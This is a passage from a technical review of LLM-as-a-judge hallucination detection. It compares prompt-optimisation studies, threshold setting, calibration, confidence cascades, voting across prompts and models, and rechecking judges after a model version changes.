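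Other changes to the system helped as much as prompt optimisation, or more. Giving GPT-4o-mini the retrieved evidence raised its English overlap from 0.44 to 0.56. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged an overlap of 0.61 across the 14 languages without prompt optimisation, the same as GPT-4o achieved with it.

It is also unclear how much room there was for improvement. Members of the team labelled the English validation items themselves, and their average overlap with the official labels was only 0.43. The best member scored 0.48, which was still below the team's best system. Annotators may agree that a date is wrong but disagree on whether to mark the date or the whole phrase. Tuning a prompt on such labels can raise its score by matching where annotators tend to begin and end a marked passage, without finding more errors.

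### The same optimiser with 45 labelled items

Two of the same researchers, Huang and Lane (2026), later tested MIPROv2 on a wider range of material. For *SHAM-Bench*, they combined six datasets into nine test sets with 6,461 answers. They took five further items from each set for tuning, 45 in all, and had the optimiser maximise F1, which here compares the tokens the judge marks with those the annotators marked.

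GPT-5-mini's average score across six tasks was 0.498 before optimisation and 0.497 after. Letting the model reason before answering had already raised it from 0.425 to 0.498. The unchanged average conceals some large movements:

| Test set | Items | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM, English questions | 154 | 0.642 → 0.520 | 0.55 → 0.41 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Biographies | 152 | 0.525 → 0.476 | 0.49 → 0.40 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
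| FAVABench, open questions | 261 | 0.260 → 0.271 | 0.26 → 0.23 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| Translations | 479 | 0.435 → 0.437 | 0.38 → 0.37 | 0.66 → 0.70 |
| RAGTruth, text from structured data | 900 | 0.528 → 0.536 | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
| RAGTruth, questions | 875 | 0.603 → 0.636 | 0.61 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.66 |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 900 | 0.541 → 0.575 | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.56 → 0.62 |
| FaithBench, summaries | 745 | 0.387 → 0.422 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
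| Summaries by pre-LLM systems | 1,995 | 0.514 → 0.554 | 0.55 → 0.51 | 0.61 → 0.76 |

Recall rose on all nine sets and precision fell on six, so the new prompt mainly made the judge mark more text. This helped where the judge had been marking too little. On Mu-SHROOM, the same English data as in the competition, token recall was already 94% with the old prompt, and marking more text mostly added errors.

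The loss on Mu-SHROOM comes from where the marks begin and end. Huang and Lane also scored whole sentences, counting a sentence as flagged if the judge marked anything in it. On this measure, the Mu-SHROOM score was 0.944 before optimisation and 0.943 after, and the score on biographies rose slightly. A team that only needs to know which sentences to check would therefore have lost almost nothing. The average token score gives each task equal weight, and both large losses are on small sets. If every answer counted equally, the token score would have risen by about 0.023.

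Huang and Lane blame the tiny tuning set, to which the optimiser seems to have adapted too closely. Differences in labelling probably contributed. Some annotators mark a single wrong word and others a whole phrase, so one prompt can't match every dataset. When the team tuned on Mu-SHROOM's own validation items in 2025, overlap on the English test items rose. Only five of the 45 items here came from that set. However, the judges also differed, and no experiment has separated these causes.

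Wrong labels may also have skewed the optimisation. The untuned judge completely missed 2,524 passages that annotators had marked, and GPT-5.4 classed 64% of them as labelling errors, though no person checked its classifications. If they are even roughly right, several of the 45 tuning items could have had wrong labels.

### The score that the optimiser maximises

Huang and Lane also tuned a prompt for OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, and its average token-level score rose from 0.425 to 0.435. The score on RAGTruth questions rose from 0.539 to 0.790, while the score on text from structured data fell from 0.495 to 0.360. The corresponding sentence-level scores after optimisation were almost identical, at 0.790 and 0.362, which may help explain these changes.

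Token and sentence scores normally differ, because picking the right sentence is easier than picking the right words. They are equal when the judge marks nothing, because an answer without hallucinations then gets a perfect score at both levels and a hallucinated one gets zero. The overall score is then the share of answers in the set that contain no hallucinations. The optimiser had most likely found a prompt with which OLMo marked almost nothing in these two sets. Such a prompt scores well wherever hallucinations are rare, so a higher average F1 can come from a judge that detects fewer hallucinations.

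The experiment by Lemos and colleagues on data-analysis code shows that the effect of optimising for a particular score depends on the errors the judge already makes. Judging by the published rates, half of the code samples contained errors planted by GPT-4o-mini, such as faulty syntax, wrong logic or unreachable lines. The optimiser searched for worked examples that maximised recall in one run and accuracy in another.

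| Judge | Examples selected for | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No examples | 100% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Recall | 96.0% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Correct verdicts | 94.6% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No examples | 70.6% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Recall | 85.6% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Correct verdicts | 76.0% | 79.1% |

Before optimisation, GPT-4o-mini caught every planted error but also flagged about 71% of the correct code. Its recall couldn't improve, but selecting prompts for correct verdicts cut the false-alarm rate to about 31%. Llama had the opposite problem, missing 29% of the planted errors, so selecting prompts for recall worked better.

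In a separate run, MIPROv2 rewrote a very short prompt for GPT-4o-mini without adding examples, and accuracy rose from 37.3% to 74.0%. Half of the samples were hallucinated, so the original prompt did worse than random guessing, which would score 50%. Reversing all of its verdicts would have given 62.7%. The optimised prompt was still less accurate than the longer hand-written prompt with well-chosen examples, which scored 82.0%.

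These figures are based on little data. Lemos and colleagues don't give the size of the test set, but the scores are consistent with about 50 items judged three times each. In that case, one hallucinated item would account for 4 points of recall. GPT-4o-mini also inserted the errors that it later had to detect, and these may be easier or harder to detect than errors that models make by accident.

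### Better separation or a moved threshold

The largest well-tested improvement comes from Snowflake, a data-software vendor. Its *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad* describes tuning a GPT-4o judge that rates from 0 to 3 how well a source supports a statement. Ordinary runs of the DSPy and TextGrad optimisers brought no improvement. The examples that DSPy selected didn't help on new inputs, and TextGrad's criticisms of a mixed batch of items conflicted with one another.

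Snowflake then looked for a dataset in which the judge kept making the same mistake. On RAGTruth, only 57% of the statements the judge accepted were supported by the source, compared with 62% over the whole benchmark. Snowflake ran TextGrad on this dataset alone, with a loss function that penalised accepting unsupported statements most heavily. After 15 rounds, TextGrad had added two sentences to the prompt. One is an instruction to "Consider indirect or implicit evidence, or the context of the statement". The other requires that "high scores are only given when there is clear supporting evidence".

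The first sentence helps the judge avoid rejecting statements that follow indirectly from the source. It also mentions sparing "potentially factual claims", which comes close to replacing faithfulness with factual correctness, so a team that wants strict faithfulness should probably reword it. The second sentence makes the judge stricter, which was the aim of the loss function.

Snowflake measured the result on 11,000 other items from all 11 datasets in the benchmark. It counts "grounded" as the positive verdict, so its false positives are missed hallucinations. Misses fell from 2,504 to 1,088, and false alarms rose from 561 to 624.

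A stricter threshold alone would also reduce misses and add false alarms. The recall and error count for the original prompt imply roughly 4,600 supported and 6,400 unsupported statements. These counts are enough to estimate separation (d′) and threshold (c) using signal detection theory. The table also gives the estimates for a test on citations, described below.

| Prompt | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
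|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, original | 61% | 12% | 1.44 | 0.44 |
| Snowflake, optimised | 83% | 14% | 2.05 | 0.07 |
| Citations, original | 87% | 47% | 1.21 | −0.53 |
| Citations, optimised | 75% | 22% | 1.42 | 0.05 |

The Snowflake judge became stricter, but under this model its ability to separate hallucinations from supported statements improved even more. If the threshold alone had moved, the judge would have missed about 2,340 hallucinations at the new false-alarm rate, instead of 1,088. The estimate of 4,600 supported statements is uncertain, because the rates for the optimised prompt imply closer to 4,200, but other plausible splits give a similar rise in d′.

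A more serious doubt is that the formulas assume smoothly distributed scores, while this judge gives only four ratings. With the old prompt, the judge may already have given most unsupported statements a 1 or a 2, so that a higher cut-off would have caught them. Snowflake reports neither the cut-off nor an AUROC. Applying every possible cut-off to the original ratings would settle this without new calls to the judge.

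Snowflake tuned two other judges in the same way, and one result suggests that the wording of an edit may not predict its effect. One of these judges decides whether a retrieved passage is relevant to a query. TextGrad added a warning to its prompt against false negatives (relevant passages that the judge rejects). Recall then fell from 0.90 to 0.87 and precision rose from 0.47 to 0.51, the opposite of the warning's intended effect.

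The citation results come from *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), which tested GEPA. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, decides whether a bibliography entry is valid, without looking anything up. Some of the faulty entries cite papers that don't exist, and others give a real paper the wrong authors or venue. GEPA optimised the judge's prompt for balanced accuracy on 200 entries. To stop GEPA from writing the answers into the prompt, the researchers told its proposer to describe failures in general terms and not to copy titles, author names or statistics about the data.

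Balanced accuracy rose from 70.0% to 80.0% on the 200 tuning entries and from 70.2% to 76.1% on 831 new ones, so the gain was roughly two fifths smaller on the new entries. There, the false alarm rate fell from 46.8% to 22.4%, but the share of faulty entries the judge caught also fell, from 87.1% to 74.6%.

The threshold explains much more of the change here than in Snowflake's test. With the original separation and the best possible threshold, balanced accuracy would have been about 72.8%. The threshold alone could therefore account for 2.6 of the 5.9 points gained, and better separation for the other 3.3. With 831 entries, the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the part due to separation is less certain.

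Rewording a prompt without any search can change error rates just as much. Kim and colleagues also tested a terse version of their prompt, written this way, on 150 entries. With GPT-5.1, false alarms fell from 58.0% to 21.2% and detection fell from 91.4% to 72.0%, so balanced accuracy rose by almost 9 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same prompt lowered balanced accuracy from 89% to 84%. These figures exclude entries where the judge abstained, and 150 is a small sample. Still, anyone testing an optimiser on a long prompt should include a short version in the comparison.

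Using a stronger judge helped more than optimising the prompt. With the original wording, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.0% of the faulty entries in the same test set and had a false-alarm rate of 20.5%, for a balanced accuracy of about 85%. Kim and colleagues conclude that tuning the prompt did not bring the small model up to the level of the large one. They optimised the prompt for Haiku only, so the test doesn't show how much Opus might have gained.

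### Comparing the gains

The studies use different scores, so their gains can't be ranked against each other, but readers can judge how far to trust each gain from the size and origin of the test data.

| Study | Optimiser and judge | Items for tuning | Held-out items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarmah and colleagues | MIPROv2, GPT-4o | 1,125 from six sources | 375 from the same sources | Accuracy +5.0 points, or +1.0 by micro F1 |
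| Huang and colleagues | MIPROv2, GPT-4o | The competition's validation items | The official tests in 14 languages | Overlap +0.02 on average |
| Huang and Lane | MIPROv2, GPT-5-mini | 45 from nine sets | 6,461 from the same sets | Token F1 −0.001 |
| Kim and colleagues | GEPA, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 used to compare prompts | 831 built from other papers | Balanced accuracy +5.9 points |
| Snowflake | TextGrad, GPT-4o | Probably a few hundred, from one source | 11,000 from 11 sources | Misses −1,416, false alarms +63 |
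| Lemos and colleagues | Example search, GPT-4o-mini | Not stated | Probably about 50 | Accuracy +18 points |

The three largest improvements all began with prompts that led to one kind of error far more often than the other. The code judge flagged 71% of sound samples, the citation judge flagged 47% of valid entries, and Snowflake's judge missed about 39% of unsupported statements. The prompts in the HaluBench and SHAM-Bench tests had no such large overall imbalance, and optimisation barely changed their overall scores. Six studies are too few to establish a rule, but counting misses and false alarms separately is an easy way to judge whether optimisation is likely to help much. If the imbalance comes from the wrong criterion, rewriting that criterion by hand may be enough, since doing so generally improved agreement with the human labels in Valjakka and colleagues' experiment.

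Snowflake's test is the most demanding in one respect, because TextGrad used only one of its 11 datasets to edit the prompt. Most of the other tests took their tuning and test items from the same sources, so they measure how well a prompt works on material similar to what it was tuned on. A judge in use may later have to assess different material. Kleinkop and colleagues found, with other kinds of judge, that repeated optimisation can restore agreement with human ratings after such a change.

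None of the six studies reports how much its result varies when the optimiser runs again from the same starting prompt. Lemos and colleagues repeated their tests three times, but that measures variation in the judge's verdicts, not in the prompts the optimiser finds. A single run may find an unusually good or bad prompt by chance, so a gain of one or two points on the test set is weak evidence of what another team would get from the same optimiser.

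## Making the verdict depend less on one wording

In the Snowflake and citation tests, part of the gain came from a shift in the threshold. A developer whose judge returns a probability can move the threshold directly, without changing the prompt. Combining verdicts from several prompts or models also helps, as does rechecking the judge whenever something changes. These remedies require extra labels, extra calls to the judge, or both.

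### Setting the threshold on labelled answers

To set a threshold, the developer runs the judge on labelled answers, sorts the sound ones by suspicion score and decides how many false alarms are tolerable. With 300 sound answers and a limit of 10%, the threshold goes just below the 30th-highest score. The share of hallucinated answers above the threshold is the judge's recall at that false-alarm rate.

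Setting a cut-off for a strict limit on the false-alarm rate requires many sound answers. *IdeaLens* (2026), a study of detecting AI ideas in long texts, set a cut-off only where at least 25 false alarms were expected. By that rule, a 10% limit requires 250 sound answers and a 1% limit requires 2,500.

Adjusting thresholds also makes comparisons between prompts fairer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes two judges compared at their default settings as "two arbitrary points on two different curves", and the same is true of two prompts. In the invented example from the first section, prompt B caught 90% of the hallucinations and prompt A 75%, but B's false-alarm rate was 20% and A's was 10%. If scores follow the normal model used earlier, raising B's cut-off until its false-alarm rate matches A's lowers its recall to 80%. B's lead then shrinks from 15 points to 5, or two of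 the 40 hallucinated answers.

If the judge's probabilities are accurate, the developer can calculate the cut-off from the harm that each error does. Let p be the probability that an answer is hallucinated. Passing the answer has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_alarm. Flagging is therefore better when

p > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss).

If a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off is 0.2.

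A benchmark team that only reports how often a model hallucinates can correct the total instead. If the judge flags a share f of the answers, and H and FA are its recall and false-alarm rate on labelled items, the estimated share of hallucinated answers is

(f − FA) / (H − FA).

Prompt A flagged 23% of the answers, which gives (0.23 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10) = 20%. Prompt B flagged 34%, which gives (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 20%. Both match the true share, although the raw figures differ by 11 points. The match is exact because the error rates come from the same 200 answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a team can reuse the two error rates for a new model's answers without more human labels if the judge makes errors on those answers as often as before. This condition may not hold if, for example, the new model writes much longer answers.

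### How far to trust the probabilities

Some recent judges, called decision models, choose a label from a fixed list and return a probability for each label without writing text. Liu and colleagues compared five of them with gpt-6-sol on 9,852 items covering five types of hallucination. They prompted gpt-6-sol to state its own probabilities and used a cut-off of 0.5 for all verdicts.

That cut-off suited some models badly. On answers based on a source, Perplexity's model and gpt-6-sol had the same balanced accuracy, but Perplexity's model erred mainly by missing hallucinations and gpt-6-sol by raising false alarms. Under the normal model, if both cut-offs were set to give a 10% false-alarm rate, recall would be about 85% for Perplexity's model and about 80% for gpt-6-sol. This is a rough estimate from one pair of error rates per model, but it suggests the two judges differ more than their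 equal scores imply.

The best cut-off also varies with the task. JEV, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, missed 81% of the contradictions in one set of reasoning chains, but when checking whether answers followed the user's instructions, it wrongly flagged 56% of those that did.

A judge is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that verdicts given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Four of the decision models were mildly overconfident: their average confidence was 4 to 12 points above their accuracy. For gpt-6-sol the gap was 16 points. It was at least 90% confident in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. The dataset explained 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence, while the choice of model explained only 15%, so a judge that is well calibrated on one kind of answer may not be on another.

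A developer can still set a threshold on labelled data when scores are poorly calibrated, since that only requires hallucinated answers to score higher than sound ones, but poor calibration does affect the cost formula. A common fix is Platt scaling, which replaces each score s with σ(as + b), where σ is the squeezing function from the probe formula and a and b are fitted on labelled items. If a is positive, the answers stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

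Chandler, Surve and Su (2024), in *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)*, applied this scaling to probabilities computed from five prompts' verdicts on summaries. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 23.8 to 4.7 points, even though the scaling was fitted on other datasets. Such transfer isn't reliable. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, fitted a similar correction for each of three tasks on a small sample. On new items, the corrections improved JEV's probabilities for hallucination verdicts but worsened them for the other two tasks, in which JEV chose the better of two answers.

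No adjustment helps if the judge lacks the evidence it needs. Li and colleagues also had JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 check 200 general answers without any reference. The judges matched the human labels only 53.5% to 56% of the time, close to chance, but their average confidence was between 91% and 96%.

Replacing an LLM judge with a decision model saves money, but decision models also take written instructions, so wording can still affect their verdicts. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per task and did not test this. In a small check by Li and colleagues, JEV changed none of its verdicts in 96 repeated requests but changed 4 of 48 when they paraphrased the instructions. No judge they tested changed more. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured how often twelve kinds of bias change a judge's verdict. After subtracting chance variation, the typical decision model changed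 11.5 verdicts in 100, and the typical LLM judge from 2026 changed 9.7.

### Passing doubtful answers to another judge

Confidence can also determine which answers a second judge checks. In a confidence cascade, the first judge checks every answer and passes on the share of verdicts it is least confident about. The second judge may then pass some on to a third. Liu and colleagues built cascades from the three best decision models for each type of hallucination. They tried 36 combinations of settings for the share passed on and reported the one with the highest balanced accuracy.

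Choosing the settings on the same items that measure the result inflates that result, an effect called the winner's curse. The researchers therefore also chose the settings on four fifths of the items and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Type of hallucination | Items | Best single decision model | gpt-6-sol | Cascade, settings chosen on the scored items | Cascade, settings chosen on other items |
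|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 1,621 | 78.9 | 81.6 | 82.2 | 81.7 |
| Invented or unverifiable facts | 1,616 | 82.7 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 84.4 |
| Conflicts with or goes beyond the source | 2,675 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 84.6 | 84.2 |
| Contradicts itself | 1,646 | 73.3 | 77.1 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Breaks the user's instructions | 2,294 | 71.1 | 78.9 | 71.8 | 71.4 |

The correction lowers the cascade's scores by at most about half a point, and the cascade still beats the best single decision model on the first three types. Its corrected lead over gpt-6-sol is small enough to be chance on all three, but the cascade costs only 1% to 3% as much. The corrected scores may still be slightly too high, because the researchers used all the items to choose and order the models.

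For answers based on a source, the best cascade passed a fifth of the Perplexity model's verdicts to JEV and gained 2 points. Lowering the Perplexity model's cut-off might have achieved as much without a second judge. If the normal model is roughly right, a cut-off that gives 10% false alarms would raise the Perplexity model's balanced accuracy from 82.7% to about 88%. Developers could try this first, since it needs no extra calls.

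On self-contradictions, every cascade that passed any answers to another model did worse than Perplexity's model alone. The other decision models were no better on the answers that were difficult for Perplexity's model. A cascade needs a second judge that is more accurate on those answers, which is why many designs pass them to a larger, more expensive model.

Li and colleagues tested such a design only on choosing the better of two answers, with GPT-6 Astra checking JEV's uncertain verdicts. They found that about 100 labelled items can be enough to set the threshold if the developer is cautious. Choosing the threshold that looked best on those items carried about a 45% risk of losing more than 2 points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone. Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to be acceptable reduced that risk to about 5%.

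### Voting over several wordings

The developer can also run several paraphrases of the detection prompt and average the resulting probabilities or take a majority vote of the labels. If each wording shifts an answer's score by an independent random amount with standard deviation s, the shift in the average over m wordings has standard deviation s/√m, so using four wordings halves it. Averaging doesn't correct an error that all the wordings share.

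An invented example shows how much that matters. A judge checks 400 answers and is right on 80% of them with any one wording. On 300 answers, all the wordings give the same verdict, which is right 240 times. On the other 100, each wording is also right 80% of the time, but the wordings' errors are independent of each other. Across all 400 answers, the correlation between the errors of any two wordings is then 0.75, the value used earlier for paraphrases.

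| Rule | Right on the 300 | Right on the 100 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 240 | 80 | 320 (80%) |
| Majority of three | 240 | 90 | 330 (82.5%) |
| Majority of nine | 240 | 98 | 338 (84.5%) |

If the wordings' errors were fully independent, a majority vote of nine would be right on 392 of the 400 answers. Here, voting takes nine times as many calls but corrects only 18 more verdicts, and no number of extra wordings could bring the total above 340. Even this gain is optimistic, because wordings tend to disagree on difficult answers. If each wording were right on only half of the 100 answers, voting would not increase the number of correct verdicts.

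Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.75, nine paraphrases are worth 1.3 votes.

Chandler and colleagues tested voting as a way to judge whether summaries were faithful to their sources. They used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, with five prompts that differed in method as well as wording. They also tested other rules for combining the verdicts, including LabelModel, which estimates each prompt's reliability and weights its vote accordingly. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

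| Test set | Range of the five prompts | Majority vote | Weighted vote (LabelModel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (AggreFact-XSUM) | 61.8–69.1 | 69.6 | 71.9 |
| HaluEval summaries | 66.4–72.7 | 70.4 | 71.7 |
| Interview summaries (MediaSum) | 60.2–66.6 | 64.3 | 66.3 |
| Meeting summaries (MeetingBank) | 64.3–73.2 | 73.7 | 79.4 |

The majority vote beat the best prompt by half a point on two of the four sets and lost to it on the other two. However, the best prompt varied from set to set, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which one to use. Averaged over the four sets, the majority vote scored 69.5%, the best single prompt 68.5% and the average prompt 66.9%. Voting therefore helped mainly by protecting against the choice of a poor prompt.

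The weighted vote averaged 72.3%, mostly because of its large gain on meeting summaries, where the margin of error is about 5 points. It was also one of 16 combining rules the researchers tried, so its lead is probably inflated. Using nine prompts instead of five did not consistently improve results, though the four added prompts ran on the weaker GPT-3.5.

### Voting with different models

A vote among different models, rather than among different prompts for one model, may be no more accurate than the best single model. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 items. In two of the sets, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to checking faithfulness. The majority scored 72.0% on the main set, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%), and 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best model on the other two. The models' errors on the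 main set had an average correlation of 0.39, so nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Newer and stronger models may not solve this. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes their votes equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including those from different companies.

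Two studies tested combinations of models directly on hallucination detection, with similar results. Ren and colleagues tried three combinations on real conversations. None beat the best single model on any measure, though the combinations performed more consistently. Liu and colleagues found that a majority vote of three decision models scored about a point higher than the best of the three on the two kinds of factual error, but lower on the other three types of error.

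These comparisons slightly favour the single model, because the researchers used the test items to identify the best one. A team with no labels might still prefer a vote to picking one model arbitrarily. A team with labels can check whether its best judge alone does as well for less money. A team that votes can save calls by running the third judge only when the first two disagree. This gives the same verdicts as a full vote of three, and it roughly halved the cost for Liu and colleagues.

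### Cutting false alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses LLM judges to find responses that may call for a change to its products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms came to dominate the results. When a second model re-examined 140,000 failures the judges had reported over six months, it disagreed with 94% of them.

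The team changed three things across 21 evaluators, each of which is a judge with its own rubric for one kind of failure:

- Most evaluators now run the same judge and rubric three to five times, and flag a response only if every run fails it.
- Each evaluator has its own judge model, chosen from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4.
- Many rubrics became more lenient. Depending on the evaluator, a failure now has to be unambiguous, dominate the response, or be evident from the response as a whole instead of from one item on a checklist.

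On 2,482 synthetic test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while confirmed failures among them rose from 24 to 43. Precision therefore increased from 0.6% to 48.9%. The evaluators also caught all of a separate set of 570 severe failures, which the team had written to be obvious.

Repeating the runs mainly removes flags that vary from run to run. If the runs are independent, a sound response that the judge fails half the time will fail all three runs only 12.5% of the time. A sound response that it fails 95% of the time will still be flagged 86% of the time. The rule also misses more real errors, since a hallucination that the judge catches in 80% of single runs is caught in all three only 51% of the time. Most responses need about one call because the program stops as soon as a run passes the response.

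Because the team made the changes together, the contribution of each is uncertain. In an early test on three evaluators, including the one for factual accuracy, moving from one run to three cut flags by about 40% with the rubric unchanged, a small part of the overall 98% reduction. The final factual-accuracy evaluator uses only one run, so the drop in its flag rate from 1.93% of cases to 0.04% came entirely from the new model and rubric. Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubrics contributed most overall.

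The precision figure is weak evidence of how well the evaluators detect hallucinations. Most of them check other things, such as excessive praise or reading level, and 30 of the 43 confirmed failures were truncated or malformed responses. The evaluator for ungrounded claims went from flagging 4.15% of the cases to flagging none, and nobody labelled the unflagged cases to see what it missed. The team also tuned and tested the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases, and checked the old flags partly with automatic rules but the new ones only by hand.

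Softer rubrics need particular care in hallucination detection. If a response failed only when the failure dominated it, a long answer with one invented date would pass, which changes the criterion. MagicSchool did not apply that rule to factual accuracy or ungrounded claims, but it told both evaluators to judge the response as a whole.

### Checking again after a change

A judge's verdicts can change even if its prompt doesn't. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to the judge model lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day, and the team had to confirm that the product had not become worse. *Dear Algo* (2026), a study of a search and recommendation system, argues that testing a judge validates only the tested combination of model version, prompt, rubric, scale, generation settings and threshold. Changing any of them calls for a new test.

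The model may matter more than the prompt. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's exam-marking test, judges that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of the ambiguous items, compared with 17.5% for judges that differed only in how detailed the prompt was. Teams can't always tell which version of a model they are using. For four of the six models that Liu and colleagues tested, the records contain only a general name, not a specific version.

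*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares older and newer versions of LLM judges that score research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each. Paraphrasing the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores but had no effect on the previous version's, so a prompt that works well with one version may fail with the next.

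They propose running the old and new judges on a fixed set of labelled items, which takes about 200 calls. For a hallucination judge, their rules would translate roughly as follows:

- If most answers now get the same score, don't use the new judge with this prompt.
- If the new judge ranks the answers differently, by more than a repeat run would, judge earlier answers again before comparing them with new ones.
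- If the scores have only shifted, set a new threshold.

Zhang and Yang set the limits for these rules after seeing some of their data, though the rules also gave a plausible diagnosis for two later upgrades. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 disagreed about whether a proposal passed in 33% of cases, and adjusting GPT-5.5's scores on 48 labelled proposals reduced this to 19%.

A fixed set reveals changes in the judge or the prompt, but not in the answers the judge receives. When those answers change, for example because the product starts to produce longer ones or draw on new documents, the team has to label a sample of recent answers and measure the error rates again.

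Published results would also be more reliable if researchers tested each judge with several prompts, preferably written independently so that the prompts don't all reflect one person's reading of the task. Researchers could then report the average score, the range, and how often verdicts change when the same prompt runs twice. With GPT-4 Turbo on the meeting summaries, a paper using only one of Chandler and colleagues' five prompts could have reported a balanced accuracy of 64% or 73%, depending on the prompt.
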